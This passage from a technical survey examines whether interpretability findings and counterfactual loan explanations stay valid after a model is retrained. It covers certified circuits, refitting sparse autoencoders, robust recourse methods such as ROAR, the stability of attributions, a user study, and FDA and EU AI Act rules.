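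A circuit can also change when researchers search with different examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes of this kind. Suppose that a team has 50 duck photographs and any method for finding circuits. The procedure is:

1. Delete each photograph with probability p, and find a circuit using those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
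3. Include a component if the searches give strong evidence that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ.
4. Exclude it if its chance of being left out is above τ. Otherwise, mark it as undecided and leave it out of the final circuit.

A short argument explains the guarantee. If someone replaces one duck photograph, each search has a probability p of deleting that photograph anyway, in which case the replacement makes no difference. A component's chance of selection can therefore fall by at most 1 − p. After r replacements, additions or removals, it can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the chance was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

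τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph. For text, they used values of p up to 0.99. At 0.99 the guarantee covers 59 changed prompts, but each task had only 100 prompts, so each search used about one prompt on average.

The proof shows only that a majority of searches would still select the component after the change, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem states. With the image settings, the component's chance of selection could fall from just above 0.95 to 0.55. A second run of the full procedure would then mark it as undecided, and the published circuit would change.

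The guarantee applies only to one fixed set of weights. It also does not cover a large shift in the data, such as replacing all 50 summer photographs with winter ones.

### Rediscovering circuits on shifted images

Anani and colleagues tested larger shifts by experiment. They found circuits for ImageNet classes, searched again using four sets of unusual or altered images, and measured the overlap. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and the overlap varied less between classes. This is encouraging because certified circuits are smaller, and smaller circuits overlap less by chance. But the team compared the circuits at the sizes where certification improved accuracy most, which may have favoured their method.

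The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely for both methods. This dataset contains objects outside the network's classes, so there is little reason to expect the same circuit. Repeating the search on unchanged data gave much steadier results, with an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds.

The accuracy figures need more caution. On the misleading photographs in ImageNet-A, the full network was 7% accurate, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a bias towards the circuit's own class. Testing each circuit on other classes as well would show how large that bias is.

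### Refitting, sharing a dictionary or rechecking

Refitting a probe is often practical. Tsatsos, for example, needed only 450 labelled prompts. Refitting an autoencoder takes more resources. Even if the network had not changed, a new seed might leave many features without a match in the old autoencoder, so people would have to label them again.

Starting from the old autoencoder's weights keeps the features in the same order, but the labels still need checking because a shared start can make features look more stable than they are. Adapting the old autoencoder also may not repair all the damage. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models trained over several generations on generated text. For a Gemma model, adapting the autoencoder greatly reduced the damage on one middle-layer test. On a test of removing spurious cues, it reduced the damage but didn't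 consistently eliminate it.

For pruned networks, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) considers a cheaper alternative, pruning the old autoencoder too.

Better training can make refitted features easier to match. Brzozowski and Chung constrain each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of 1. This made autoencoders from different seeds more similar without adding any settings to tune. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize new autoencoders. After brief further training, the new autoencoders were nearly as good at reconstruction as ordinary ones.

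A crosscoder deals with the matching problem more directly by learning a joint dictionary of features for two versions of a network, so it can indicate which features they share and which are new. Tsatsos cites work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who used crosscoders to compare base and chat models. The method requires activations from both versions, so a team has to keep the old weights. Because the dictionary is itself trained, the team should also check whether another seed gives the same list of shared features.

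Rechecking takes the least effort and should probably come first. A team can run the same inputs through both versions and correlate each feature's strengths, as Duan did. Features with high correlations can keep their labels for now, while the others need new examples and perhaps new names. For a probe, the team should check false alarms at the cutoff actually used as well as AUROC. For a circuit, the team can search each version several times to see whether the results differ more between versions than between repeated searches of the same version.

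These checks on a language model can often use public text as input, but the makers of a bird classifier would again need photographs of ducks.

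## Is an explanation given to a person still valid after the model is retrained?

A team can recheck its feature labels after an update, but it can't easily take back an explanation it has given someone. A loan applicant who was rejected for low income may spend a year raising it, and by the time they reapply, the lender may be using a different model.

Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been higher", are the most vulnerable to retraining. Researchers call such an explanation *recourse* when the person can act on it. The explanation describes only the model that made the decision, and it stays true of that model. But people treat it as advice about their next application, and the advice works only if the retrained model would accept them after they make the change.

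### How retraining breaks the advice

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 2 × income + savings − 10 and accepts anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 3 scores −1. Raising their income to 3.5 would bring the score to exactly 0, so the lender recommends that. The lender then retrains the model, and the weights become 1.8 and 1.1. The applicant returns with an income of 3.5 and scores

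1.8 × 3.5 + 1.1 × 3 − 10 = −0.4

A retrained model can reject a loan applicant who did what the lender recommended. Ordinary counterfactual methods are prone to this because they look for the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, which leaves the applicant barely above the threshold.

Safer advice leaves a margin. If each weight might change by up to 0.2, the worst case is that both fall, to 1.8 and 0.8. The applicant then needs an income of at least (10 − 0.8 × 3) / 1.8, or about 4.22, which means raising it by 1.22 instead of 0.5. The retrained model in this example would have accepted them at about 3.72, so an applicant who followed the robust advice would have raised their income more than necessary.

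### How often advice fails after real changes in the data

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) measured this kind of failure on three datasets: German credit data in original and corrected versions, small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012, and students at two Portuguese schools. For each dataset, they trained one model on the initial data and another on the shifted data, then checked whether following advice based on the first model would lead to a favorable outcome under the second.

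They also proposed a remedy, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which looks for the advice x′ that minimises

max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(M_δ(x′), 1) + λ c(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's current situation, c is the cost of the change and λ sets how much cost matters. M_δ is the model after a change δ to its weights, Δ is the set of changes considered plausible, and the loss ℓ is high when acceptance is unlikely. ROAR alternates between finding the weight change that most increases the loss for the current advice and adjusting the advice to reduce the loss and the cost.

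The table gives results for logistic regression, with cost measured as the total change across features. CFE and AR are two ordinary counterfactual methods.

| Change in the data | CFE: still valid (cost) | AR: still valid (cost) | ROAR: still valid (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected records | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Later years | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Another school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

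Ordinary advice failed between 46% and 84% of the time. ROAR's advice stayed valid much more often, but it required changes two to nearly four times as large as AR's. Upadhyay and colleagues say ROAR achieves this robustness without substantially larger changes, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Larger changes also don't always make advice more likely to stay valid. On the business loans, CFE's advice required larger changes than ROAR's and was valid less than a third as often.

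They also prove an upper limit on the extra cost, but it is very loose. For the limit to hold with 95% probability, one of its terms must be 1.22 times the largest distance between any two data points.

For a neural network, ROAR works on a linear approximation of the model near the applicant, and its advice is less reliable. On the corrected credit records, only 78% of it worked even on the original network. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's advice for a neural network can require a change larger than the distance between the two most different people in the dataset. Few applicants could make a change that large. The paper also reports that ROAR's changes were up to 30 times as large as those of its own method, though that method protects against people carrying out advice imprecisely, not against model updates.

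A lender could also protect applicants by continuing to use the old model, for a fixed period, to judge anyone who followed its advice. The lender would then bear the cost of the update, which would be high if the old model no longer predicted repayment well. But the lender is better placed than the applicant to foresee an update.

### Guarantees and the changes they cover

Several later methods come with proofs or probability estimates, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the next model:

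- RNCE certifies that advice holds for every weight change within a small interval.
- APΔS draws random weight changes within set limits and gives a probabilistic certificate.
- BetaRCE draws models from a set that the user defines, which can include retrained models, and estimates a lower bound on the probability that the advice holds.
- RobX gives no certificate. It checks that the current model still accepts slightly altered versions of the recommended profile, and otherwise moves the advice towards an accepted person in the training data.

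Testing advice against random weight changes can support a certificate. If fewer than 99.5% of the possible changes leave the advice valid, the chance that 1,379 random changes all leave it valid is below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.1%. So if the advice passes every draw, the team can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of such changes leave it valid. But this holds only for changes drawn in the same way, and retraining doesn't draw weight changes at random.

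Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how much this matters by comparing six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four tabular datasets, using small neural networks. They checked the methods' advice against eight kinds of changed model, including networks with slightly altered weights, a new random seed, resampled training data or a different architecture. Each network had 200 changed versions, none of them used to generate or tune the advice.

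The certificate was correct, but it covered only small weight changes, which were a poor stand-in for retraining. They were the mildest of the eight kinds of change and altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for resampling the training data and 4.57% for a new seed. On a breast-cancer dataset, 94% of APΔS's advice remained valid after small weight changes, but only 11% did after retraining with a new seed.

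Other methods did much better. In every combination of dataset and change, at least 99.4% of RobX's valid advice stayed valid, as did at least 95% of RNCE's and more than 91% of BetaRCE's. RNCE's certificate doesn't cover retraining either, so Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute its success after retraining to how they retrained the networks.

A robustness score can mislead if it counts only advice that was valid to begin with. On a wine-quality dataset, 93.1% of ROAR's valid advice survived the change, but only 72.8% of its advice had been valid for the original network. Multiplying the two gives 67.8%, the share of people whose advice would have worked both before and after the change.

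Here too, the method that recommended the smallest changes was never the most robust. But larger changes did not always improve robustness. On a dataset of home-equity loans, a stricter setting for RobX raised the average size of the recommended changes from 0.959 to 1.367 without making the advice noticeably more robust.

The high survival rates probably overstate how well these methods would work for a lender over several years. All the retrained networks learned from the same pool of data, with some records resampled, added, deleted or relabelled. None learned from data from a later period or another place, unlike the models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested. A change in the economy could move the decision boundary much further than retraining with a new random seed does.

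Other work refines these approaches. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's framework but aims for the best possible solution, which ROAR's step-by-step search may miss. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) generates advice using an ensemble of plausible models. A single setting, the minimum average probability of acceptance across the ensemble, controls how cautious the advice is. A lender could use it to offer applicants an easier option and a safer one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes probabilistic guarantees for random forests that account for the randomness of retraining.

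### When the main reasons change

Lenders may also explain a rejection by listing the features that counted most. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how often retraining changes such a list. They trained neural networks on three datasets, covering life expectancy by country, home-equity loans and personal income. For life expectancy, they trained one network on data from before 2012 and another on the full dataset. For the other two, they added a little random noise to the training data. The old and new networks started from the same random weights, so a different random seed can't explain the results.

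The table shows how often the three most important features stayed the same and kept the same signs:

| Explanation method | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 18% | 7% | 62% |
| LIME | 27% | 18% | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP | 13% | 19% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% | 96% |

With Kernel SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, about four in five loan cases would have had a different list of main reasons after retraining. LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random sampling, so some of their instability may be noise. But plain gradients use no sampling, and they were even less stable on the loans. The income dataset has only six features, which makes agreement easier. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. This averaging makes its lists steadier, but it could also hide real changes in the model, as with smoothed saliency maps.

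Meyer and colleagues derive a bound that explains which training choices matter. For explanations based on gradients, it has the form

average change in explanation ≤ K (√(L d / γ) + C)

Here d is the distance between the old and new datasets, found by pairing their examples as closely as possible. L measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, K measures how strongly the gradients respond to changes in the weights, and C is a small constant. γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. The proof assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that training always finds a single best solution. Neither assumption is strictly true of neural networks, so the bound is more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting the size of a change.

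The first remedy is stronger weight decay. On the life-expectancy data, increasing γ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the average change in gradients from 0.150 to 0.003. Some of this fifty-fold drop may have come from the gradients getting smaller, which would shrink any difference between them. But weight decay also made the lists of top features more stable, and those lists don't depend on the gradients' overall size.

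The second is to replace ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner, with a smooth alternative called softplus. This cut the change in gradients from 0.150 to 0.076. Lower learning rates, larger batches and shorter training also helped. None of these choices can make attributions fully stable, because complete attributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline, so they have to change when that difference changes.

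Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the old model instead of retraining from scratch. In their experiments, this reduced the change in weights from 3.50 to 1.53, but the change in gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122. The new dataset in these experiments contained all the old examples or noisy copies of them. A team that fine-tuned only on new applicants would risk catastrophic forgetting, and its explanations could become less stable.

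A stable list of reasons doesn't guarantee that advice will work. In the credit example, income had the larger weight before and after retraining, but the applicant who raised it to 3.5 was still rejected. If the new weights had been 1.5 for income and 1.6 for savings, savings would have had the larger weight, but the same applicant would have scored 0.05 and been accepted. Lenders that give both reasons and advice need to test them separately.

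### How people react to changed explanations

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied people who use a model's recommendations to make decisions. Participants judged 15 cases, learned that the model had been updated, and judged 15 more. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it. After the update, all groups received the same predictions, but the explanations stayed the same for some groups and changed partly or almost completely for others.

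In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. They noticed when the explanations changed, but the changes did not reliably affect their trust in the model or their satisfaction with it.

The other two experiments, with 394 and 412 people, concerned whether borrowers would default on a loan. In one, the explanations first cited features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month the loan was issued, and then switched to sensible ones such as income. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations in the group with the largest change, compared with the group whose explanations stayed the same. In the other, the explanations switched from sensible features to irrelevant ones, and satisfaction fell by 0.39. Reported trust moved in the same directions, though less clearly.

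None of this reliably changed how often people followed the model's recommendations. Even people who saw a model switch from relying on income to relying on the month of the loan agreed with it about as often as before. So if a model starts relying on a spurious cue, showing users the new explanation may not be enough to protect them.

Among participants who had understood the first model well, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to believe that the update made the model more accurate. They had no feedback on its accuracy, so they may have assumed that updates improve models. Wang and Yin suggest that systems should highlight what has changed in an explanation and say why it changed.

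The explanations in these experiments were very simple, and the participants were online workers judging other people's loans. Someone who had spent a year following a lender's advice might react much more strongly to a new set of reasons.

### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices whose models change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both models that update automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", and models that people update by hand.

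A plan describes the intended changes, sets out the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but US law allows the agency to set requirements for a plan's labelling and for the device's performance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the guidance calls for labelling that discloses the plan and describes the changes made under it.

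None of the three parts specifically requires explanations to stay consistent. In one of the FDA's examples, described by Healthcare Dive, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms and has to show that they have fallen significantly. The retrained alarm could pass that test while relying on different vital signs, and doctors who had learned to interpret the old alarm might not know. The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

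The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but its main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

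As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one, much as under the FDA's procedure. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, including the AI system's role. This right covers the decision already made. It doesn't require a lender to accept an applicant who later follows its advice, or to warn earlier applicants that a new model has made their advice outdated.
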